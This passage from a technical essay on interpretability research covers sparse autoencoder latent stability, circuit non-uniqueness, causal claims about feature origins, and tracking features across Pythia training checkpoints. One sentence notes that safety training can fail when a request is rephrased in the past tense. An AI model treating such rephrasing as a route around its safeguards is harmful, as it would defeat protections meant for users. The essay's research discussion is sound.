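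Retraining the dictionary is a better way to tell whether an entry reflects the network or the method than checking how well its name scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the names could still score well, but the share of stable latents, meaning those that reappear when the dictionary is retrained, fell sharply.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the dictionary instead. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or kept each decoder direction's cosine with its starting value at 0.8 or more. These restricted dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

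The limit of 0.8 still lets this version learn a good deal, because a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value and reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was initially perpendicular to it. Even so, the usual scores hardly distinguish a dictionary that was free to learn the right directions from one that wasn't.

### Controlling false discoveries

Researchers often search a dictionary for latents connected with something specific, such as sentiment. If the dictionary has 32,768 latents and the test wrongly passes 5 per cent of unconnected ones, about 1,600 would pass by chance even if none were connected with sentiment.

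Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls this with *knockoffs*. For each latent, a program generates an artificial twin that has the same correlations with the other latents but is made without using the sentiment labels. A classifier then learns to predict sentiment from latents and twins together, and each latent gets the score

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

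where $\beta_j$ is the weight the classifier gives the latent and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight it gives the twin. If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many got above $t$ by luck. The method picks the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

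and $q$ is the share of false discoveries the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active latents at one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews and $q = 0.1$. It selected 129 latents, so at most 11 had equally strong negative scores. On average, at most a tenth of such selections should be false if the twins imitate the latents well. Enkhbayar generated the twins from a Gaussian distribution, which only roughly fits activations that are never negative and often exactly zero.

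Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 75 per cent as noise or spurious correlations, because a latent for place names would fail this test and could still be an excellent feature. The test also can't show whether a selected latent reflects anything the network learned. A latent from an untrained network might pass easily if it were active only on "awful". Knockoffs are best for controlling how many latents a researcher links to a label, once other checks have shown that the latents are worth linking.

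### Whether theory allows a unique answer

If many dictionaries fit the activations equally well, better training won't help, so it's useful to know when only one dictionary is right. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an autoencoder *identifiable* if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same directions and nearly the same latent activations for every input, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

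Autoencoders that learn the same directions can still have different activations. The earlier dictionary of directions in a plane included $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_4 = d_1 + d_2$. An autoencoder that can use up to two latents at a time can represent the vector $d_1 + d_2$ with latents 1 and 2 or with latent 4 alone. Two encoders could therefore share this dictionary and reconstruct every input perfectly, but activate different latents. Nelson and colleagues prove that such dictionaries exist in general.

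One condition that prevents this is that a combination of latents must produce a vector of about the same length as the list of its activations $z$:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

where $D$ is the matrix of directions and $\delta$ is small. In the example, the activations 1, 1 and −1 on latents 1, 2 and 4 have a squared length of 3 but produce the zero vector, so the condition fails. Checking every possible combination is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require this only of latents that are active on some pair of real inputs. If it holds, reconstruction is accurate and the data are varied enough, two runs must nearly agree.

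"Varied enough" is a demanding requirement. Among other things, for every feature there must be pairs of inputs that share only that feature. Two texts containing "short" also share "starts with S", so the guarantee doesn't cover the kind of hierarchy that leads to absorption.

Nelson and colleagues changed the autoencoder to bring it closer to these conditions. On artificial data, the overlap between the sets of latents active in two runs (the number active in both divided by the number active in either) rose from 0.11 to 0.997. On Pythia-160M, an ordinary TopK autoencoder had an overlap of 0.40, although matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81. Allowing negative activations raised the overlap to 0.63, but the full set of changes lowered it to 0.38. They suspect that training fails to find the best solution. These results show that a latent can recur with nearly the same direction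 but be active on different passages, and so get a different name in the catalogue.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that much of the older theory assumes a particular process behind the data. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) openly make a similar assumption, that each activation really is a sparse sum of *atomic features*, and then test its consequences. They prove that if these features occur in enough different combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many latents at once.

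Real dictionaries are probably far too small to hold every atom. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove that a nearly optimal dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is how often atom $i$ is active, the sum covers all atoms rarer than the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The theorem gives no value for $C$, so it can't show which latents in a given dictionary are atoms.

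The theory makes three predictions, which the researchers tested on two models that turn whole texts into vectors:

- *Latents in small dictionaries should persist in larger ones.* About 70 per cent of directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries, up to 131,072 latents.
- *Dictionaries trained on different text should overlap.* They shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, shared at most 15 per cent.
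- *A general feature that splits should return in a large enough dictionary.* Recovery of "starts with a" fell as the dictionary grew and then rose again. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more latents at once, so splitting may be mainly a result of too strict a limit on active latents.

These results fit the theory, but they don't establish that atoms exist, and vectors for whole texts may behave differently from a language model's activations at each token. They are also compatible with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, if most of the unmatched latents are imperfect approximations of rarer atoms. Korznikov and colleagues saw something similar on artificial data in which some features were much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder types explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly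 all of them among the most common. This is a problem for research on origins, because a rare feature with a narrow source in the data would be the easiest to trace but is the least likely to be recovered correctly.

### Circuits that change under small disturbances

A circuit built on latents can be unstable even when the latents are sound. Suppose a TopK dictionary keeps two latents, and the three largest readings are 3.00, 1.02 and 1.00. If removing a latent in the previous layer lowers the second reading to 0.99, the third latent replaces the second, and its activation jumps from 0 to 1.00. An attribution graph can't predict this because it includes only the latents that were active before the change.

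*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that removing one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, across five public pairs of TopK dictionaries. On one pair, the graph's median error in predicting the new activations was 0.739, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Selecting the top latents again after the predicted change cut the error to 0.121. A ReLU pair, in which latents do not compete to be active, had an error of 0.075 without this step.

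However, the corrected graph predicted the model's output less accurately than the ordinary graph. On a test of subject-verb agreement, its error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The latents that switched on or off implied a larger change than the network had made, and the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct cancelled the excess. Much of the switching therefore seems to come from the dictionary.

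The cutoff also makes graphs from different seeds look less alike than they are. Li rewrote the latents of one dictionary as mixtures of another's and recovered 85 per cent of the graph between the first dictionary's active latents. When Li used only the latents active in the second dictionary, the figure fell to 47 per cent, mostly because this excluded latents just below the cutoff.

Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs don't depend on a dictionary, but they may not be unique either. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a standard task where GPT-2 must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158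 and 1,289 connections and both got every example right, but they shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

Only 11 connections appeared in every circuit found in 20 searches. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a single mechanism. But it could also be evidence for one, because 20 random sets of connections would almost certainly have none in common, and the 11 alone were enough to get over 90 per cent of examples right. Chen and colleagues reply that these connections are essential only when the task mixes two word orders. For each order separately, they found working circuits that avoided the three most important of the 11.

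The result also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.06 when they only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every word. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that two ways of removing the rest of the network, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activity with values from other inputs, led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on one version of a task often failed on another.

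Chen and colleagues still consider such circuits meaningful because they affect the output, but regard each as one of several ways the network can do the task. Anyone explaining how training produced "the" circuit for a task would therefore need to specify which circuit they mean and why the others don't count.

### When an entry counts as a property of the network

The strongest evidence that an entry reflects the network would be a latent that recurs across dictionaries trained from different random seeds, preferably with different sizes and training text, and that is active on the same passages each time. Even if a latent recurs in ten out of ten further runs, its true rate of recurrence could still be as low as 74 per cent, and supporting a rate of 95 per cent takes 59 recurrences in a row. Changing the latent should also change the output more than changing a comparison latent does,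 under more than one method of ablation. Agreement with a method that uses no dictionary, such as grouping parts of the network by how they respond to changes in the data, would be further evidence.

The untrained baseline helps to answer a separate question, whether training is needed to explain the latent. Paulo and Belrose found a latent for percent signs in both of their dictionaries. It may well be a property of the network, but since it responds to a single symbol, a randomised network might yield it too, in which case the tokens and the architecture would be enough to explain it. A latent for adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes", also appeared in both dictionaries, with a cosine of 0.97. It covers several words, so it would be a better candidate for being explained by training if no randomised copy produced a match.

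If only a group of latents or a subspace recurs across dictionaries, the entry should describe that group or subspace. If the only evidence for a latent is a good name and a dictionary that reconstructs well, the entry should describe it as a product of that dictionary. Even if a latent passes every check, the evidence covers only one trained network, because all these comparisons retrain the dictionary but not the network. Testing whether the feature would form again requires retraining the network.

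## What a claim about a feature's origin has to say

Suppose a latent passes all these checks, and ablating it makes the network much worse at some task. Even a perfect ablation can't establish that training produced the latent because the network needed it for that task. Ablation measures the latent's effect in the trained network, which is a different causal question from why training produced it.

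### The feature as cause and as effect

Training can be written as a procedure $T$ that turns data $D$, an architecture $A$, initial weights $\theta_0$ and an optimiser $O$ into final weights $\theta^*$. An ablation keeps $\theta^*$ fixed, removes the feature and measures the change in some performance score $P$:

$$P(\theta^*) - P(\theta^* \text{ without the feature})$$

A question about origin concerns a measurement $m$ of the feature itself, such as an induction head's prefix-matching score, and compares two training runs:

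$$m\big(T(D, A, \theta_0, O)\big) - m\big(T(D', A, \theta_0, O)\big)$$

Here the second run uses different data, $D'$, but we could instead change the architecture, the initial weights or the optimiser. The feature is the cause in the first comparison and the effect in the second, so we can't infer the second difference from the first.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablation removes a neuron from a network that trained with it in place. Ablation therefore can't show whether the network needed to learn what the neuron does. If several neurons do the same job, removing one may have no effect even though the job is essential.

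Ablation can also make a useless part look essential. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) describe how this could happen to a structure that was useful only early in training. For example, one unit might add 3 to a later reading, and another unit, learned afterwards, might subtract 3. Together they contribute nothing, but ablating the first leaves an error of −3.

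### Cause, alternative and outcome

A full claim about a feature's origin includes a cause, an alternative to compare it with, and an outcome. The cause may be particular training examples, a statistical property of the data, the architecture, the initialisation or the optimiser. The outcome may be whether the feature exists, when it appears, how strong it is or what form it takes.

"Induction heads form because language is repetitive" is a vague claim. It doesn't specify the kind of repetition, what less repetitive text would look like, or what would have happened with such text. The experiments by Aoyama and colleagues support a fuller version:

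> A two-layer GPT-2 model is trained on a billion tokens of English web text, with batch size and context length fixed. Raising the share of text chunks that contain a repeated pair of tokens makes the model's best prefix-matching score rise faster once it starts to rise.

The cause is the share of chunks with a repeat, the alternative is the same training with a lower share, and the outcome is the speed of the rise. With a different outcome the claim could be false, since repetition had no clear effect on when the rise began:

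| Change | Start of the rise, in training steps | Speed of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | earlier | no clear effect |
| Longer context | earlier | faster |
| More chunks with a repeated pair | no clear effect | faster |

Even "when" needs a definition. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of training steps $U$ before induction heads appear, given batch size $B$ and context length $C$:

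$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

Doubling the batch size reduces $U$ by about 23 per cent, so induction heads form after fewer steps. But each step processes twice as many tokens, so the model trains on about 55 per cent more text before the heads appear.

The choice of alternative matters just as much. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* left the text unchanged but removed the reward for copying. It trained a billion-parameter model with a loss that excluded every token completing a pair already seen in the same context, which was 31.7 per cent of all tokens. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads than a normally trained one. Because learning from fewer tokens might alone have weakened copying, the researchers also trained a model with equally many tokens excluded at random. After 5,000 steps, the normal model repeated random sequences correctly 93.7 per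 cent of the time, the randomly masked model 93.5 per cent, and the model with no reward for copying 13.3 per cent. The main results come from one random seed, but the gap is very large.

Other experiments intervene on the training examples or the model's computation. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) reports that removing or adding a small set of influential examples changed how induction heads emerged, while doing the same with random examples had no effect. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes holding parts of the computation fixed throughout training to see which ones affect the head's sudden formation.

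A claim should also specify what stays the same between the runs. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two common meanings of the question "which examples produced this behaviour?" One is what would happen if the model were retrained on reshuffled data without certain examples. The other is how each example affected this particular run at the point where it occurred. The answers can differ because examples seen later in training have more influence on the final model.

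### Saphra's argument from evolution

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) that researchers who look only at finished models can easily misread what they find. Saphra's opening example is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, Europeans thought that a cuckoo's egg honoured the nesting bird by giving it a chance to show Christian hospitality. They were right that the bird fed the cuckoo chick devotedly, but only an evolutionary account of the cuckoo's behaviour made it clear that the bird was being tricked.

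Saphra compares many explanations of neural networks to *just-so stories*, such as "How the Leopard Got His Spots", which give a trait a pleasing purpose or cause without evidence about its history. For example, researchers have found that language models represent words more similarly when the words are close in a sentence's grammatical structure. This might mean that the models analyse grammar, or only that phrases like "football match" are common. Saphra thinks that evidence from training favours the grammar explanation for some models, because they learn long-distance relations more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases.

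A structure in a finished network might also be *vestigial*, meaning it was once useful but no longer is, like the human tailbone. It might be a side effect that was never useful. Or it might have formed only because something else formed first, as a complex eye requires an earlier ability to sense light. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports a possible case of this dependence in a small language model, where features that stabilised early came to organise 64 per cent of the active features.

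Saphra proposes that researchers repeat their analysis on several checkpoints. In one of Saphra's own projects, classifiers trained from different seeds fell into clusters that handled new inputs differently. One cluster could have contained slower runs that would later join the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

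In the 2025 Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra distinguished *how* a model works from *why* it works that way. Someone may find a neuron that is active before French output and show that strengthening it produces more French, without knowing why the model works that way. Saphra added that if a structure is responsible for an ability, we might expect the two to arise together.

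That expectation can rule explanations out, but two things can arise together without one causing the other. Induction heads normally appear just as models become much better at using context, which led Olsson and colleagues to suggest that the heads enable many kinds of learning from the prompt. The model that got no reward for copying is evidence against the broad version of this idea. On 34 tasks that require new answers, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China, it averaged 19.5 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent for the normal model. When the researchers excluded prompts that happened to contain the answer, they found that the two models acquired this ability at about the same time.

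### Neurons that matter only early

Saphra's main example of a possibly vestigial structure is the *class-selective neuron*, which responds much more to one category of image than to the others. Leavitt and Morcos measured selectivity as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Adding the network's average score to the loss let them discourage selectivity throughout training.

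Preventing selectivity raised ResNet18's test accuracy by more than 2 per cent. In ResNet20, trained on different images, Leavitt and Morcos could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and almost eliminating it lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent. Saphra told Quanta that preventing selectivity improves performance, which was true of ResNet18 but not of ResNet20.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, varied when the penalty on selectivity began. In ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell within a few more. A strong penalty from the start left the network clearly less accurate, but the same penalty had little effect if it began after the first pass or later. Removing the most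 selective neurons also did more damage at early checkpoints than at late ones.

"Vestigial" therefore seems a fair description of these neurons in the finished ResNet-50, but they were probably useful at the start of training. A strong penalty might also harm an untrained network in some way unrelated to selectivity, and a penalty one-twentieth as strong made little difference whenever it began. Ablating the neurons only in the final network would correctly show that they are unimportant there, but would miss this earlier role.

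### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

Chen and colleagues, including Saphra, tested another structure that Saphra had listed as a possible just-so story. They studied BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to its adjective and another to its verb. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation *syntactic attention structure*.

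Earlier studies had shown that such heads can identify grammatical relations, and that removing them from a trained model does more damage than removing other heads. But across 25 copies of BERT trained from different seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of this structure and the model's grammatical ability.

During normal training, the structure appeared abruptly, and grammatical ability improved sharply soon afterwards. To test whether the first contributed to the second, the researchers added a term to the loss:

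$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i, j)$$

Here $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ adds up the strongest attention that any head gives from one word to the other in each direction. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative one promotes it. They trained three models with each setting and tested grammar on pairs of sentences, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". The results after 100,000 steps were:

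| Syntactic attention | Loss | Correct sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, the models' grammar never improved sharply. This is much better evidence that the structure helps the model learn grammar than the earlier ablations provided. But the suppressed models still scored above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they learned a good deal of grammar in some other way.

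The other two rows suggest that syntactic attention has drawbacks as well as benefits. Promoting it did not improve the grammar score and made the loss much worse. Suppressing it briefly at the start produced a slightly lower loss than normal training, though this advantage faded in longer runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention competes with another strategy, probably one that uses more distant context, which the model learns sooner if syntactic attention is unavailable. This alternative appeared at around 6,000 steps, and when suppression lasted well beyond that point, the usual surge in syntactic attention never came.

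The penalty may also have affected something closely related to syntactic attention. For example, grammatically linked words are often neighbours, so the penalty could have made it harder to use nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, but reply that the penalty was narrowly targeted and that grammatical ability always improved after syntactic attention appeared, even when they changed the timing.

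In this experiment, syntactic attention is the cause and grammatical ability is the outcome. The experiment helps explain where the ability came from, but not why training produced syntactic attention. To explain that, someone would have to change the training text or the architecture and measure how syntactic attention changes.

### The case for describing first

A researcher can't compare two training runs without a measurement $m$, and $m$ comes from a description of the feature. For example, Elhage and colleagues worked out what induction heads do before anyone measured when they form.

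Some uses of interpretability may never need an account of origin. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a finished model relies on a certain latent when it refuses harmful requests. The auditor needs good interventions on a wide range of requests, and the training history would not change the result. Saphra accepts that some claims, such as which neurons respond to a property, need only the finished model. The history is often unavailable anyway, because companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints.

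Biderman and colleagues reply that repairs to finished models are often brittle. For instance, safety training can fail when someone rephrases a request in the past tense. Such failures show that we need better methods, but not yet that studying training will supply them. The argument is stronger for future models, because a developer can't learn from an audit of one model which change to the data would keep an unwanted feature out of the next. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise treats describing mechanisms and explaining how they develop as complementary work.

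### Tinbergen's four questions

Biologists have long separated such questions. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, proposed four that a full explanation of a behaviour should answer. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply them to AI, building on earlier work by Rahwan and others:

| Question | For an animal | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What in the animal causes the behaviour? | What internal mechanism causes it? |
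| Development | How does it develop during the animal's life? | How do data, architecture and training method produce it? |
| Function | What is the behaviour for? | What purpose does the system serve, or what are its consequences? |
| Evolution | Through what historical stages did it evolve? | What market and social incentives shaped the dominant kinds of model? |

This scheme places training under development, whereas Saphra compares it to evolution. The scheme also uses the word "function" differently, so a feature's effect on the network's output, which researchers test by ablation, falls under Tinbergen's *mechanism*.

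Saphra acknowledges that gradient descent isn't literally evolution. Engineers choose the loss, so they know exactly what training rewards, while biologists have to infer what natural selection favoured. A more useful difference is that researchers can train a second network from the same initial weights, on the same data in the same order, with one thing changed. Biologists can repeat evolution only in special cases, such as bacteria in a laboratory, and nobody can rerun the history of the cuckoo without its hosts.

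It is hard to change only one thing. Text with fewer repeated pairs may also differ in subject or style. Networks trained from different seeds also vary under otherwise identical conditions, so each condition needs several runs. Repeated runs are affordable for a model with 50 million parameters but not for the largest models, where researchers have to rely more on saved checkpoints and estimates of what retraining would do.

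## Dating a feature across training checkpoints

Saved checkpoints from an ordinary training run can show when a feature appeared, without any new training. This is fairly simple for an attention head, because its place in the network is fixed and a researcher can plot its prefix-matching score over time. A latent has no fixed place, so the researcher first needs a way to recognise it from one checkpoint to the next.

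Most of the relevant studies use Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints each. The checkpoints were saved at step 0, at step 1 and each doubling up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so step 1,000 comes after about 2 billion tokens, and the whole run covers about 300 billion.

### A separate dictionary for each checkpoint

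The obvious way to date a feature is to train one sparse autoencoder per checkpoint and look for matching latents. However, a latent at step 10,000 with no match at step 1,000 may not be a new feature, because even two autoencoders trained on the same activations shared only 42 per cent of their latents in the test by Paulo and Belrose.

*Features have life history. And we should care* used this method at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, matching latents whose activity on the same 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. It reports that features appeared and disappeared about 40 times faster in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards. Much of that difference could come from the spacing of the checkpoints, because the first comparison covers 1,000 steps while the other five cover an average of 28,400 each. If mismatches between dictionaries made the same number of latents look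 new in every comparison, the rate per step would be 28 times higher in the first interval, even with no real change of pace.

The same study found that what a latent responds to settles before its decoder direction does. By step 1,000, the activity of the 50 or so most persistent latents already resembled their final activity, but their decoder directions were still close to random relative to the final ones. The method favours this result too, because it matches latents by activity rather than direction.

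Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, introduced SAE-Track, a method that trains a dictionary for each checkpoint. Each dictionary after the first starts from the weights of the previous one and trains briefly on the new activations. Latents therefore keep their numbers, which makes them easier to compare across checkpoints. For Pythia-410M, the first dictionary needed 300 million tokens and later ones needed 5 to 15 million. One latent was initially active on the word "firm" in any sense ("a firm threat", "the US firm"), but by the end of training it was active only when the word meant a company.

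Latents for single tokens were present from the beginning, while latents for broader concepts mostly formed gradually. A latent's direction kept drifting after its meaning had settled. Because Xu and colleagues did not match latents by activity, this result is useful evidence that meaning settles before direction.

Inherited weights could make features look more continuous than they are. To test for this, Xu and colleagues started at the final checkpoint and worked backwards, and the overall course of development looked the same. Individual latents are less reliable, since a latent can keep its number but change meaning. The researchers consider strict tracking of the earliest latents impractical.

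They also used a measure that depends on only one dictionary. They took the 25 contexts that most activated a latent at the end of training, and calculated how similar the network's activations in those contexts were at each earlier checkpoint $t$:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\cos}\big(\text{contexts for latent } i\big) - \overline{\cos}\big(\text{random contexts}\big)$$

Here $\overline{\cos}$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations. For most concepts, $M_i$ rose smoothly. The measure fails when all activations point in nearly the same direction, as they did early in the training of one GPT-2 model.

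### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A *crosscoder* needs no matching, because it learns a single set of latents for all checkpoints together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it in a preliminary note as a way to share latents between layers or between models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. To apply it to training, a researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint $c$ and collects the activation $h_c(x)$ for each token $x$. Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, but the latent activations $f$ are common to all:

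$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\, h_c(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_c(x) = W^c_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lVert h_c(x) - \hat h_c(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d^c_i \rVert$$

The vector $d^c_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds at checkpoint $c$. A latent has one activation per token but a separate direction at each checkpoint. As Lindsey and colleagues explain, this method treats a feature as the same across checkpoints if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction changes.

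The length of $d^c_i$, its *decoder norm*, indicates how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint $c$. Each bit of length adds to the penalty, so it pays only where it reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose that a latent has activation 1, and that on those inputs an early checkpoint extends 0.2 along the latent's direction and a late one extends 1.0. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty shortens each norm by $\lambda/2 = 0.1$, just as it lowers latent activations in an ordinary autoencoder. The norms are therefore 0.1 and 0.9, and the *relative decoder norm* is

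$$\frac{\lVert d^{\text{late}} \rVert}{\lVert d^{\text{early}} \rVert + \lVert d^{\text{late}} \rVert} = \frac{0.9}{0.1 + 0.9} = 0.9$$

A value near 0 means the latent belongs mostly to the early checkpoint, a value near 1 means it belongs mostly to the late one, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both. The true strengths would have given 1.0/1.2, or about 0.83, so the penalty exaggerates the difference between the checkpoints. If the early strength had been 0.1 or less, its norm would have been zero and the feature would have looked absent from the early checkpoint. This kind of penalty can therefore make a feature seem to appear later than it did.

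Decoder norms are comparable only within one latent, because doubling a latent's activation on every token and halving all its decoder vectors changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. Researchers therefore usually divide each latent's norm curve by its own maximum.

A latent's norm at an early checkpoint can also reflect something simpler than the final feature. If a latent comes to respond to "man" as the subject of a sentence, an early network that only recognises the word would still have a distinctive activation on those inputs, so the crosscoder would give the latent a nonzero norm at that checkpoint.

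### When latents form in Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 latents for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. Their penalty, unlike L1, levels off for strong contributions, and a latent can switch off at checkpoints where its decoder norm is small. A latent that is absent at a checkpoint still has a small positive norm there, so a norm slightly above zero doesn't show that the latent is present.

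To check what the norms measure, Ge and colleagues trained probes to predict from one checkpoint's activations whether a latent was active. Larger norms went with smaller probe errors, with an average correlation of −0.867, so a latent's norm at a checkpoint tracks how easily a linear classifier can detect the latent's inputs there.

Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random starting weights, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. These resemble the latents that dictionaries find in untrained networks. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at different times after that, some rising abruptly and others gradually.

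Latents usually lasted once they formed. Most stayed above a threshold norm in more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. The maximum for a latent that forms at step 1,000 is about 66 per cent, because only 21 checkpoints come from that step or later.

The direction of a typical latent also changed sharply around step 1,000, becoming almost perpendicular to its earlier direction. It then turned more slowly, and at the end of training it still clearly resembled its direction just after the change. A method that recognises features by direction would therefore have lost track of most of them at that point.

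In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues used simple rules to find latents of three well-known kinds:

| Kind of latent | Rule | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | the token before the active one is usually the same, while the active token varies | about steps 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Induction | active on the second "A" in "A B … A B" but not the first, in at least 20 cases | mostly steps 10,000 to 100,000 |
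| Context-sensitive | very active within a few kinds of text, but not active everywhere | mostly steps 10,000 to 100,000 |

This order fits the mechanism of induction, which normally needs a previous-token head first. But the same order could arise if the model simply learned easier patterns earlier. Olsson and colleagues' test of a changed architecture is better evidence for the dependence.

The date for induction also depends on whether we track attention heads or latents. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the Pythia models they studied, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. That is around step 1,000, at least ten times earlier than most of the induction latents. The heads may start copying well before the middle layer has latents specific enough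 to pass the rule.

More complex latents showed a weak tendency to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen latents from 1 to 5, and the correlation between rating and peak time was 0.309. Complexity therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in peak time, which is too little to date an individual latent.

The broad pattern was nearly identical in two more copies of Pythia-160M with different seeds, and when the crosscoder used other text or only 16 checkpoints. Latents also began forming around step 1,000 in a GPT-2 model, although its earliest latents peaked later than Pythia's. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports similar regularity for attention heads that attend to the previous token, which emerged at roughly the same checkpoints in every seed of Pythia-14M.

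### What the network learns before step 1,000

The loss falls fastest in the first 1,000 steps, when few new latents are forming. Ge and colleagues think that the network is mainly learning how often words and pairs of words occur. They compared the model's predictions $P$ with the frequencies $Q$ in 10 million tokens of text, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

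The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It dropped quickly for both single-word and word-pair frequencies, and the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach from those frequencies alone.

This could explain why few new latents form in this period. A network can predict that "the" often follows "of" from the current token alone, and even random weights preserve that token's identity. Predictions based on earlier text require information that the network must first learn to compute.

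Ge and colleagues also estimated how the latents shared the available dimensions, giving latent $i$ the share

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat d_i^{\,\top} d_j)^2}$$

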